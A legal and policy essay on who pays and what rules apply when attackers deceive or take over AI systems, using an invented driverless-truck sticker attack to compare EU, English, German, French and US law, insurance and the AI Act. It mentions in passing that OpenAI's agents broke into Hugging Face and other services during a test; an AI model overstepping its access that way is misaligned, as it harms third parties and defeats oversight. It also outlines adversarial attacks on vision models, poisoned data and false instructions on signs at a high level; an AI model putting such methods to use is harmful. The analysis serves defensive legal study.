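A company can also be behind an attack, like the one whose founder defaced signs near his competitor's plant. Under Directive 2013/40, member states must hold a company liable if somebody in a leading position commits a computer offence for its benefit, or if poor supervision allows a subordinate to do so. Article 13 of the model law similarly covers offences committed on a company's behalf or for its benefit, and the individual remains liable too. The directive's rule would probably not apply to the founder's company, because putting a sticker on a sign hardly fits any of the computer offences the directive lists.

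Punishing a company whose machine somebody else attacked is more controversial. The association of penal lawyers proposes holding companies liable for harm caused by inadequate organisation or precautions, even if no individual employee is guilty. Đurđević reports that the association rejects liability without fault and recommends licences, certification and civil remedies as alternatives to prosecution.

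Italy's proposals would make it a crime to design, sell or professionally use high-risk AI without appropriate safeguards if this puts somebody's life or safety in real danger. Il Sole 24 Ore describes the offence as applying to "anyone", not specifically to companies. The sentence would be one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the danger is to public safety or national security. Gross negligence would be enough, but with a shorter sentence. By contrast, Article 20 of the model law protects AI providers and deployers from liability for other people's crimes if they didn't know about them or acted promptly once they did.

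Under the Italian approach, the freight company's managers might buy the second sensor because they risk prison, even though the company would lose money by spending 5,000 euros a year to prevent damage that falls mostly on others. But they would need to know in advance whether the sensor is an appropriate safeguard. Without a technical standard, a court would decide this after the accident, when almost any missing precaution looks like negligence.

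## Compensation: who pays when an attacker used someone else's AI

A prison sentence for the attacker does not pay the pedestrian's hospital bills. The attacker owes compensation for all the harm he caused, but the police may never find the person who put a sticker on a stop sign, and few people could pay 1,800,000 euros anyway. American lawyers call a defendant who lacks the money "judgment-proof". *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) points out that terrorists are an extreme case, because they are unlikely to have enough assets within reach of the courts.

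Public funds for crime victims cover only some losses. The British scheme pays up to £500,000 for injuries from violent crime but nothing for property damage. It covers injuries from a vehicle only if someone used the vehicle intending to injure, so a pedestrian might get nothing if a self-driving car hit them because of a sticker someone had placed as a joke.

The victims will therefore look for somebody else who can pay, such as the truck's manufacturer, the supplier of its AI model, the freight company, an insurer, or even the town if it left the altered sign standing. Each can reply that a criminal caused the crash and so broke the chain of causation, the legal link between a defendant's conduct and the damage. Whether this defence succeeds depends on the country and the type of claim. In a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the defendant was careless, while under strict liability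 the defendant may have to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution.

### New European rules for defective products

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage their defective products cause. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which will therefore cover many of today's vehicles and robots for years. A software update that substantially changes an old machine may bring it under the new rules.

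Software now counts as a product in its own right, whether it runs in the truck or in the cloud. The pedestrian can therefore sue the company that supplied the AI model as well as the truck's manufacturer, and she can claim the full amount from either if both are liable. Volunteers who publish free open-source software outside a business are exempt, but a manufacturer that builds their software into a truck is liable for defects in that software. A digital service that the truck needs, such as a feed of traffic data, counts as part of the truck if the manufacturer controls the service.

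Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The 1985 directive already contained a similar rule, but the new example makes it much harder for a manufacturer to argue that a hacker broke the chain of causation. The manufacturer can still try to recover the money from the attacker.

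### When a deceived truck is defective

The manufacturer has to pay for an attack only if the victim shows that the truck was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the product's foreseeable uses and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements that affect safety.

A defect is fairly easy to show when an intruder takes over a truck through an unprotected wireless connection, but harder when someone puts a sticker on a road sign. The sticker may not exploit a "cybersecurity" vulnerability in the usual sense, but the general test for defectiveness does not depend on whether it does. Human drivers stop at signs with graffiti on them, and people may reasonably expect a driverless truck to do the same. The manufacturer could answer that no vision model recognises every altered sign, and that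 a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. Wang's tests would help the victim, because most of the cars resisted every sticker. A court might be more forgiving of the manufacturer if the attacker had used a specially built laser to defeat a lidar that had pulse fingerprinting.

Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under their control. Researchers have published sticker attacks since 2017, so the defence would probably fail for these attacks, though it might succeed for an entirely new kind. Member states may remove the defence for certain kinds of product if they can justify this in the public interest.

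A manufacturer that can still send updates to a truck counts as controlling it. If it failed to supply an update that would have kept the truck safe, it can't escape liability by proving that the weakness appeared only after the sale. Its position improves if it supplied the update and the freight company didn't install it. But if the truck was already defective when sold, the freight company's failure to install the update counts as a third party's omission and does not reduce the pedestrian's claim. Courts will have to decide how these rules apply together when a weakness existed from the start but was noticed only later.

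The pedestrian could hardly prove on her own how a vision model had interpreted a sign. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the truck was defective. She would be in a stronger position than the passenger in San Francisco who could not get Waymo's video. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its connection with her injury, is likely. The manufacturer may then try to disprove it.

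The directive also helps victims when many machines share a flaw. A court may find a truck defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. Once one victim of a fleet attack wins, the others may not have to repeat the technical argument.

### The truck's losses, line by line

The directive gives a right to compensation only to natural persons (human beings, not companies or public bodies), and only for certain kinds of damage. The table shows how these rules apply to the invented losses in the truck case, assuming the truck was defective.

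| Loss | Euros | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Pedestrian's injury | 900,000 | Yes | Personal injury |
| Shop and stock | 400,000 | No | Property used only for business |
| Traffic-signal cabinet | 50,000 | No | The town is not a natural person |
| Neighbours' lost trade | 450,000 | No | Purely financial loss |
| Truck and cargo | 200,000 | No | Company property, and the truck is the defective product |
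| **Covered in total** | **900,000** | | |

The manufacturer would therefore owe at most half of the 1,800,000 euros of third-party harm. The pedestrian's share includes her medical costs and lost income, and may include compensation for pain, depending on national law.

Small changes in the facts would change the result. If the shopkeeper lived above the shop and the truck destroyed her furniture, the directive would cover the furniture. It would also cover a van that she used for both deliveries and family holidays. She could claim lost earnings under the directive if the truck injured her and she couldn't work, but not if it only wrecked the shop.

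These exclusions matter even more for attacks on public services. A household that loses electricity because somebody deceived the grid's forecasting software has suffered neither injury nor property damage. A patient injured when a home ventilator stopped could claim, but would have to show that defective software had led to the power cut. A bakery that closed for the day could claim nothing for its lost income. When the failure of one service disrupts others, much of the damage may be financial loss of this kind.

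Member states may not cap what a manufacturer has to pay. A claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, which could be a problem for people injured by old industrial robots. If the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, a member state may pay victims from a compensation fund, but it doesn't have to create one.

### What national traffic law can add

The directive leaves most other claims under national law intact, and victims can sometimes recover more under traffic law. In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, is liable even without fault for injuries and property damage that the vehicle causes in operation, including damage to business and public property. The freight company could therefore owe 1,350,000 euros for the pedestrian, the shop and the cabinet, which is three quarters of the third-party harm. The law caps compensation, but the caps are higher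 for automated driving and well above the losses in this example.

The freight company could argue force majeure, which German courts accept for outside interference so unusual that even the greatest care could not have prevented the damage. Vandalism of road signs is fairly common, so this defence may fail if the attacker used a sticker. A different exception could help the company if an attacker took over the truck. Someone who uses a vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent is liable in the keeper's place, unless the keeper's own fault made this possible. Parliament wrote that rule for car thieves, and it is unclear whether an intruder who steers the truck from another country "uses" it in the same sense. A fund financed by motor insurers also compensates victims when a driver causes damage on purpose and no insurer has to pay.

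Where French traffic law applies, it protects the victim even more, because a driver or keeper can't defend a claim by blaming force majeure or a third party. But it covers only accidents, and French courts have refused to apply it to damage that somebody caused deliberately. Because the attacker acted deliberately, the pedestrian could fall outside the motor insurance system and have to apply to the state's fund for crime victims.

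### English law and the knife manufacturer

English law gives more weight to the criminal's decision. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how the private law of England and Wales applies to unintended harm from AI. The statement isn't binding, but courts are likely to take it seriously because few cases have dealt with AI.

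Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compared an AI developer with a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer presumably knows that criminals may misuse its knives, but it generally does not have to pay when one of them stabs somebody, because the attacker's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. The taskforce made exceptions for AI that is obviously dangerous and lacks suitable safeguards, and for people who could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for an exception to apply.

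The knife comparison works well when someone has a language model write fraudulent emails, but less well when someone attacks somebody else's AI. A knife in a criminal's hand works as its manufacturer intended, but a truck that an attack causes to ignore a stop sign does not. A crane that any passer-by can start from the street would be a closer comparison. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* also questions the knife comparison, because misuse of an AI model can do far more serious and widespread harm than misuse of a knife.

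The taskforce treated harm from an AI system's own decisions very differently. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its view that the developer or the company using the system was "highly likely" to be liable for the system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The sticker case has features of both, because a criminal set the trap but the truck's own software decided to drive on. The pedestrian's lawyer would stress the software's decision, and the freight company's lawyer would stress the criminal's role. A case in which an intruder steers the truck himself is closer to that of the man with the knife.

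The exceptions could still help the pedestrian after a takeover. If the freight company knew about the flaw and kept the truck on the road, it had the power to prevent the misuse. A court might also hold a developer responsible for creating a "source of danger", though A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce expected such cases to be rare. English courts have shown some willingness to extend this idea. In 2021, the Court of Appeal found it arguable that a shipbroker owed a duty of care to a worker in Bangladesh, because it had sold a ship for scrap knowing how dangerous the shipbreaking yards there were.

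Issuing software updates can increase a developer's risk of liability in England. The taskforce thought that a developer who had already sent out updates to deal with risks was more likely to have assumed a duty of care. This could encourage developers not to issue updates. A&O Shearman expects developers to worry more about withholding an update, since that makes an accident more likely and may breach a duty that exists anyway. The EU directive avoids the problem for manufacturers that control a product's software, because a missing safety update counts against them.

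English law also has strict product liability, under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but it generally applies only when the AI is part of a physical product. The pedestrian could use it against the truck's manufacturer, but someone injured after an attack on software that a company sold as an online service could not use it against that company. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing this limit.

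A hospital may have a stricter duty to its patients. If it uses another company's AI to read scans and a fault in the tool harms a patient, the hospital could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Under such a duty, a patient misdiagnosed because someone altered a scan would not have to find that person, but it is less clear that a successful attack counts as a fault in the tool.

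In England, neighbouring businesses would probably get nothing for their lost trade. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), a contractor negligently cut the power cable to a factory. The factory could claim for metal spoiled in the furnace and the profit on that metal, but not for the profit on work it could not do while the power was off. The same rule would limit claims after an attack on the grid.

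The taskforce concluded that English law can generally deal with AI without a special liability regime. Two parliamentary committees are less satisfied. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns that some victims will get no redress and that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the companies that use their systems. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists inadequate liability and redress among ten critical gaps in British AI safety rules. These positions are compatible, because courts may well be able to decide every case under existing principles, but where nobody is at fault and no product was defective, the victim will bear the loss.

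### Hacked and merely hackable cars in the United States

Most American courts hold a company liable if it carelessly enabled someone else to cause harm and could reasonably have foreseen that harm. But some judges set a much higher standard of foreseeability than others, so the pedestrian's chances of compensation would vary from state to state.

In *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), written for the research organisation RAND, Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues applied American law to hypothetical attacks. In one, hackers manipulated traffic lights to cause collisions. In another, a hacker took over an officer's parked car and steered it into a military jet. The researchers concluded that existing law could probably handle small and medium-sized attacks, and that the makers of vehicles, components and software could all be liable.

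Earlier attacks would be important evidence, because a company that knows criminals have already exploited a flaw can foresee that they will exploit it again. The first victim of a new kind of attack may therefore have a weaker case than later victims. Courts would also have to decide whether researchers' experiments, such as those with stickers and lasers, make a crime foreseeable.

Judges would weigh the danger, including losses to outsiders, against the cost of a safer design. On the invented figures, the second sensor saves about three times what it costs, so a jury could easily find it careless to leave it out. Owners can be liable too, for example if they reject an important security update and a hacker then uses the flaw it would have fixed.

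Winkelman and colleagues also note that state law often protects public authorities from claims over how they adapt roads to driverless vehicles, but that this protection may not extend to routine tasks such as maintenance. A town that ignored complaints about a defaced stop sign for weeks could be sued over a resulting crash, even if the crash also destroyed one of the town's traffic-signal cabinets.

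A victim who wins may still not receive the full amount. Many US states divide damages according to each party's share of the blame. Suppose a jury assigned 80 per cent to the unknown attacker and 20 per cent to the truck's manufacturer. If each had to pay only its own share, the pedestrian could collect 180,000 of her 900,000 euros from the manufacturer. Some states make an exception when the company's fault was failing to protect people from such a crime. Under the EU directive, she could collect the full 900,000 euros from the manufacturer.

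Owners whose cars could be hacked, but had not been, have had little success in court. In 2015, two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet, and its manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Owners sued, arguing that they had paid too much for insecure cars. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2022 in *Flynn v. FCA* because they had not produced evidence of a financial loss. A similar case against Toyota, Ford and General Motors, *Cahen v. Toyota*, had failed by 2017. These decisions make it hard for owners to use the courts to force security improvements before an attack, but they do not prevent a pedestrian hit by a hacked car from suing.

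A later dispute about ordinary car theft may be more useful to her. Kia and Hyundai had sold millions of cars in the US without an immobiliser, a device that stops a car from starting without its key. Videos showing how to steal them then spread online, and several cities sued the companies over the thefts and the reckless driving that followed. The companies blamed the thieves. In 2023, a federal judge in California let much of the case continue because the companies could have foreseen the thefts. He did not decide whether they had to pay, but the cities' argument would apply equally well to a truck with a known flaw.

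### Proposals for strict liability

Weil and colleagues propose strict liability for some kinds of AI harm and compulsory insurance for certain uses. They would also consider easing the rules for technologies that prove safer than what they replace, possibly including driverless vehicles. Their approach could therefore be stricter on a household robot than on the truck.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would apply an existing American doctrine to advanced AI. Under that doctrine, people who do things like blasting with dynamite must pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, because no precaution removes the danger. Writing after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and other services during a test, Porcaro argues that the same is true of advanced AI models. Under his proposal, the company hosting a model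 and the person using it could each be liable for all the damage, and courts would not need to study the latest research to decide what reasonable care required.

Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical harm and might not extend it to stolen data. That limit would not block a claim for physical harm caused by a hijacked truck or robot, but it is harder to argue that operating a driverless truck is abnormally dangerous. The doctrine covers unusual activities that remain very risky even with reasonable care, and driverless trucks may prove common and safer than human drivers. The argument is stronger for an AI model that controls a chemical plant.

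Strict liability doesn't by itself decide who pays after a deliberate attack. In 1978, the Supreme Court of Alaska held the companies storing explosives liable after thieves broke into the store and blew it up to hide their theft (*Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund*). Under English law, by contrast, the occupier of a building did not have to pay for flood damage on a lower floor after somebody deliberately blocked a washbasin and turned on the tap (*Rickards v Lothian*, 1913). A legislature that wants to protect the victims of AI attacks would therefore have to say explicitly, as the EU directive does, that a third party's act is no excuse.

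The main objection to strict liability is that it raises the cost of machines that may prevent more harm than they cause. If manufacturers had to pay for every successful attack, some might keep a driverless truck off the market even though it would have fewer accidents than a human driver. The objection is weaker when liability requires a defect, since a manufacturer can then avoid some claims by making its product safer.

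### The argument in the European Parliament

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the product directive, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, the political groups that usually support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed in Parliament over whether to revive it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens compared faulty AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act, which sets safety requirements for AI systems.

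The split isn't entirely along party lines. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right group, is among those who have spoken of gaps in the law, according to an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

The phone charger example is a weak argument for a new law, because the product directive already makes software manufacturers liable on the same terms as charger manufacturers. The AI Act is not a good reason to reject a new law either, because it aims to prevent accidents and does not give the shopkeeper a claim for her stock. However, a breach of the Act's safety rules may help a victim prove that a product was defective.

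The withdrawn proposal would have left liability dependent on fault but made claims under national law easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The shopkeeper and the town, who get nothing under the product directive, would have benefited most. The neighbours would have gained only in countries that compensate purely financial losses.

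Van Sparrentak also wants rules that cover the testing and development of AI. The product directive does not apply until a product reaches the market or enters service. If an attacker took over a prototype robot during a trial and the robot injured a visitor, the manufacturer could argue that the directive did not yet apply. The visitor would then have to rely on national law.

### Insurers who pay first

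British law lets people harmed by some driverless vehicles avoid most of these disputes. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an approved vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victims. They don't have to prove that the vehicle was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then claim the money back from the manufacturer or anyone else who is liable.

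In the truck case, the insurer would pay for the pedestrian's injury. It would also pay for the damage to the shop and the cabinet, up to the limit for compulsory motor insurance. The insurer would have to pay even though the freight company had ignored a critical update, but could recover the money from the company. The act does not cover the truck itself, cargo carried for payment or the neighbours' lost trade.

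The act may not cover every kind of attack. Under its definition, a vehicle drives itself only when no individual is controlling it. A truck that misreads a sticker meets this condition, but one that an intruder steers remotely arguably doesn't. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, but a court would have to decide whether someone at a keyboard abroad counts as a driver. Parliament could remove the doubt by stating that the insurer must also pay after a takeover.

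Few other AI systems come with compulsory insurance of this kind. A guest injured by a hacked kitchen robot would usually have to find out whether its owner or manufacturer was liable, and would then depend on that party's insurance covering the attack.

### Losses that fall between two policies

Insurers have been excluding computer attacks from many ordinary policies. In 2017, the NotPetya malware cost the drug company Merck about 1.4 billion dollars. Several of Merck's property insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack fell under their policies' exclusions for acts of war. American courts sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024. Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, had meanwhile told its members to state clearly whether each policy covers cyberattacks. Since 2023, it has also required separate cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously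 disrupt a country.

Cyber policies often exclude injuries and physical damage because insurers designed them to cover stolen data, ransom demands and interrupted business. A company can therefore have both kinds of insurance and still find that neither pays when a hacked robot injures somebody. Exclusions for state-backed attacks are another problem, because investigators may not know for months who was responsible, as in the attacks on American waterworks.

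Some insurers have begun to exclude AI as well. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, the type that produces text and images. These could affect claims involving a robot whose language model plans its movements. They would probably not apply to a vision model that only recognises road signs, but insurers can write broader exclusions of their own.

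These exclusions need not affect victims where the law gives them a direct claim against the insurer, as the British act does. Elsewhere, an exclusion may leave them with a claim against a company that can't pay. For this reason, Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory cover for certain uses of AI. The required amount matters too. California requires companies that test driverless cars to show they can pay at least $5 million in damages, which would be ample for one crash but not for an attack on a whole fleet.

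### The cost of insuring a shared flaw

An insurer can cope with many separate accidents more easily than with one attack that causes them all. Each of the two 1,000-vehicle fleets averages one failure a year, at 1.8 million euros per failure, but the insurer needs very different reserves for them. The table uses an invented rate of 5 per cent a year for the cost of holding reserves.

| | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
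|---|---:|---:|
| Average claims per year | €1.8 million | €1.8 million |
| Reserve needed | €16.2 million, for nine failures | €1.8 billion, for all 1,000 |
| Yearly cost of the reserve | €0.81 million | €90 million |
| Yearly premium per vehicle | About €2,600 | About €91,800 |

The second premium is probably too high, because an insurer can hold one reserve against several unlikely disasters, such as a fleet attack and an earthquake, that will hardly ever happen in the same year. It may also hold less, because EU rules require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, and the shared flaw causes a disaster only once in 1,000 years. But an insurer that holds less may go bankrupt when the attack comes, leaving the victims with claims worth little. To avoid this, insurers usually limit how much a policy pays, which leaves the largest losses with the victims.

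The chance of an attack is also far less certain than in the table. Insurers know roughly how often drivers crash, but they have no comparable record of attacks on driverless fleets, and an attacker may act because a flaw has become so widespread. Weil and colleagues warn that the failure of an AI system controlling critical infrastructure could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, possibly more than insurers can cover. They suggest heavier punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to make companies take such risks into account. For example, if a flaw in 1,000 trucks injured only one person, the court could make the manufacturer pay extra because the same flaw might have injured hundreds. The manufacturer would then pay some of the cost of a possible catastrophe while it still had the money.

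Winkelman and colleagues suggest that governments consider acting as insurer of last resort for large attacks on vehicles. The US Congress did something similar after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by passing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Such a guarantee would protect victims if private insurers ran out of money. It would also reduce the pressure on fleet owners to fix shared flaws, unless the government charged them for the cover and based the price on their security.

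## Safety and security rules that apply before an attack

Liability and insurance deal mostly with damage that has already happened. A safety rule can require a precaution before an attack, such as the second sensor that the freight company would not buy for 5,000 euros a year. But the rule helps the pedestrian only if it covers the truck and makes somebody responsible for her safety as well as the truck's.

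### When AI counts as a safety component

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its safety duties on providers of high-risk AI, meaning the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name. For physical harm, the classification often depends on whether the AI is a "safety component". A 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, defines this as a component that has a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. The definition covers danger to pedestrians and neighbours as well as to the product's users.

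AI is high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. AI in products such as medical devices and lifts is also high-risk if an outside body has to check the product's safety before sale.

The amendments exclude AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A company therefore can't avoid the rules just by calling its system an efficiency tool. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives the same interpretation of the European Commission's guidance on regulated products.

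The exception could matter for the demand forecasts that caused power cuts in the simulated grid attack. A forecasting model's main purpose is to schedule power stations cheaply, but a long power cut can kill people who rely on medical equipment at home. The provider could argue that the grid's reserves, not the forecast, keep the supply safe. The traffic-light controller in the Cologne simulation is less likely to count as a safety component, because the attack caused only delays.

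### The duty to resist attacks

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take technical measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models and inputs designed to make a model err. The article therefore covers tampering with a sign that a system reads, as well as intrusion into the system itself. It doesn't name prompt injection, but a sign bearing a false instruction can also alter a system's output, so it should fall under the general duty to resist such attempts. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

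The 2026 amendments postponed these duties.

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

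The exemption covers every unit of a type and model, including those sold later. A company that sells one AI-controlled device in July 2028 can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting Article 15, so thousands of new machines could legally have the same flaw. The exemption may also discourage companies from redesigning a weak system, because a significant change would end it, though an ordinary security patch probably would not count as one.

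### Why Article 15 is hard to turn into a test

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity without giving figures. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) examined what engineers would have to measure. They take robustness to mean resistance to accidental errors and cybersecurity to mean resistance to deliberate attacks. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors but only "resilient" against attacks. They suggest that the standard for attacks is slightly lower because providers have less control over what attackers do. This distinction will be hard to apply when investigators can't tell whether a failure was caused by an attack.

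The act also regulates whole systems, whereas most researchers test models. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must assess each component and then combine the results. That could be difficult, because the attacks that fooled research models rarely worked on cars. The cars also stored signs they had detected, but this helped only against attacks that hide signs.

Researchers often measure robustness as the loss of accuracy under attack, which can mislead. In an invented example, model A recognises 98 per cent of signs normally and 80 per cent under attack, while model B recognises 75 and 70 per cent. Model B loses only 5 percentage points and A loses 18, so B looks more robust although it misses more signs in both conditions. A provider free to choose its own measure could choose the one that makes its product look best.

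A fixed test also becomes outdated as attackers adapt. Nolte and colleagues note that nobody can anticipate every attack, and the act accepts some remaining risk. They want technical standards to define how much risk is acceptable. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the act. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). As of that report's October 2026 update, they had published only one such standard, on quality management. A waterworks' AI supplier has about a year before Article 15 applies and still has no official test of whether it complies.

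### Which incidents companies must report

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, an incident with high-risk AI is "serious" if it causes death, serious harm to someone's health, "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. This applies whether or not the victim owned or used the AI.

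The word "irreversible" could exclude much of the harm from attacks on public services. Engineers restored power within six hours of the 2015 power cut in Ukraine, so a similar attack on an AI system might not qualify unless it also seriously hurt someone or damaged property. The list doesn't include businesses' lost income.

Providers must normally report an incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died and two if it disrupted critical infrastructure. They must report once a link between the AI and the harm is reasonably likely, even if they don't yet know whether there was an attack. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty as an early warning system. The reports could eventually improve the poor records of attacks on AI.

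It has a weakness as an early warning, however, because near misses do not count. If an altered sign had a 4.5 per cent chance of causing injury each time a vehicle passed, as in the truck example, an average of about 21 vehicles would pass harmlessly before the first injury, and none of those passages would count as a serious incident.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the reporting duty took effect. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so for now the duty has little practical effect. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. They must also protect these models against attacks, which could matter for robots that use one to plan their movements.

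### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network or another device, with or without AI. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must design these products securely and deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Their reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). These duties also cover products sold before that date.

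A manufacturer must give the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability or that a severe security incident has occurred. It must also inform affected users. For an exploited vulnerability, the text in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act* requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the owner's permission. A criminal's use of the UniPwn flaw in Unitree's robots would therefore trigger this duty, though the researchers' demonstration of it would not have. Once warned, owners could switch off their robots until a repair was available.

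The act is less clear about bystanders. It adopts a definition of cybersecurity that includes protecting "other persons affected by cyber threats", but where it requires manufacturers to assess the effects of an incident, it mentions the health and safety of users. A sensible manufacturer would also consider a user's guests, but the warning would go to the robot's owner, not the guests.

The Cyber Resilience Act exempts cars and trucks, medical devices, certified aircraft, marine equipment and products made exclusively for defence, mostly because other rules apply to them. Industrial robots are not exempt. If a product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can use compliance with the act to show that the product also meets the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it will protect people only if assessors check for poisoned data and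 altered inputs as carefully as they check passwords and software updates.

### Cars and trucks

Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to vehicles. The Act only requires the EU to take the Act's standards into account when writing future vehicle rules, although the law firm Paul, Weiss lists vehicles among the products due to comply in August 2028.

The main security rule for vehicles is UN Regulation 155, which has applied to all new cars and trucks in the EU since July 2024. A manufacturer must have a system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, and test its protective measures. It must also monitor attacks, be able to investigate them, and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

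The regulation includes a long list of threats, such as manipulated software updates and false messages that make one attacker look like many vehicles. The list doesn't mention stickers on road signs or poisoned training data, but manufacturers must consider any other relevant risk, which should include both.

Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protecting the vehicle and its functions. Protecting a function such as braking also helps protect pedestrians, but the regulation sets no numerical limit on how often an attack may succeed. Its duties fall on the manufacturer, not the freight company.

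Germany has stricter rules for driverless vehicles. The manufacturer must show throughout a vehicle's life that its electronics are secure and must report manipulation to the authorities immediately. The keeper, in this case the freight company, must maintain the vehicle's systems and provide a remote supervisor who can switch off the automated driving. But the supervisor may not notice that the truck has misread a stop sign until it has crossed the junction.

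The United States does not apply Regulation 155, and its road safety regulator's cybersecurity guidance for car makers is voluntary. The regulator can still demand a recall once it finds a safety defect.

### Robots and other machines

The EU's new Machinery Regulation will require "protection against corruption" from 20 January 2027. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate tampering, and the machine must record any such tampering. Its control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard.

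These rules protect anyone in the machine's danger zone, including visitors and cleaners, so they suit third-party harm better than the Cyber Resilience Act does. They clearly cover an intruder who alters a robot's software. They may also cover a printed sign that gives the robot a false order, because the sign could be a foreseeable malicious attempt to make the robot dangerous even though it corrupts no software.

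The 2026 amendments removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 15. According to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments under the AI Act and for the complete machine. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, factory robots will spend about a year and a half under rules that prohibit tampering but don't specifically mention poisoned training data.

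The Machinery Regulation excludes many household appliances, and a kitchen robot may be one of them. Such a robot would still come under the Cyber Resilience Act and the EU's general rules on consumer products. The consumer product rules treat protection against malicious outsiders as part of a product's safety where relevant.

### Operators of essential services

Operators have security duties of their own under the EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers sectors including energy, drinking water, waste water, hospitals and road traffic control. They must manage the risks to their computer systems and limit the effects of incidents on their customers and on other services. When deciding how much protection is proportionate, they must consider an incident's effects on society and the economy, which the freight company in the sensor calculation could ignore.

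Operators must also report an incident within 24 hours if it could cause severe disruption or considerable damage to other people. Unlike the AI Act, NIS2 doesn't require the disruption to be irreversible, and it covers events that could have caused damage but didn't. Operators could therefore have to report an attempt to shut down a town's water pumps through an AI system, even if staff blocked it.

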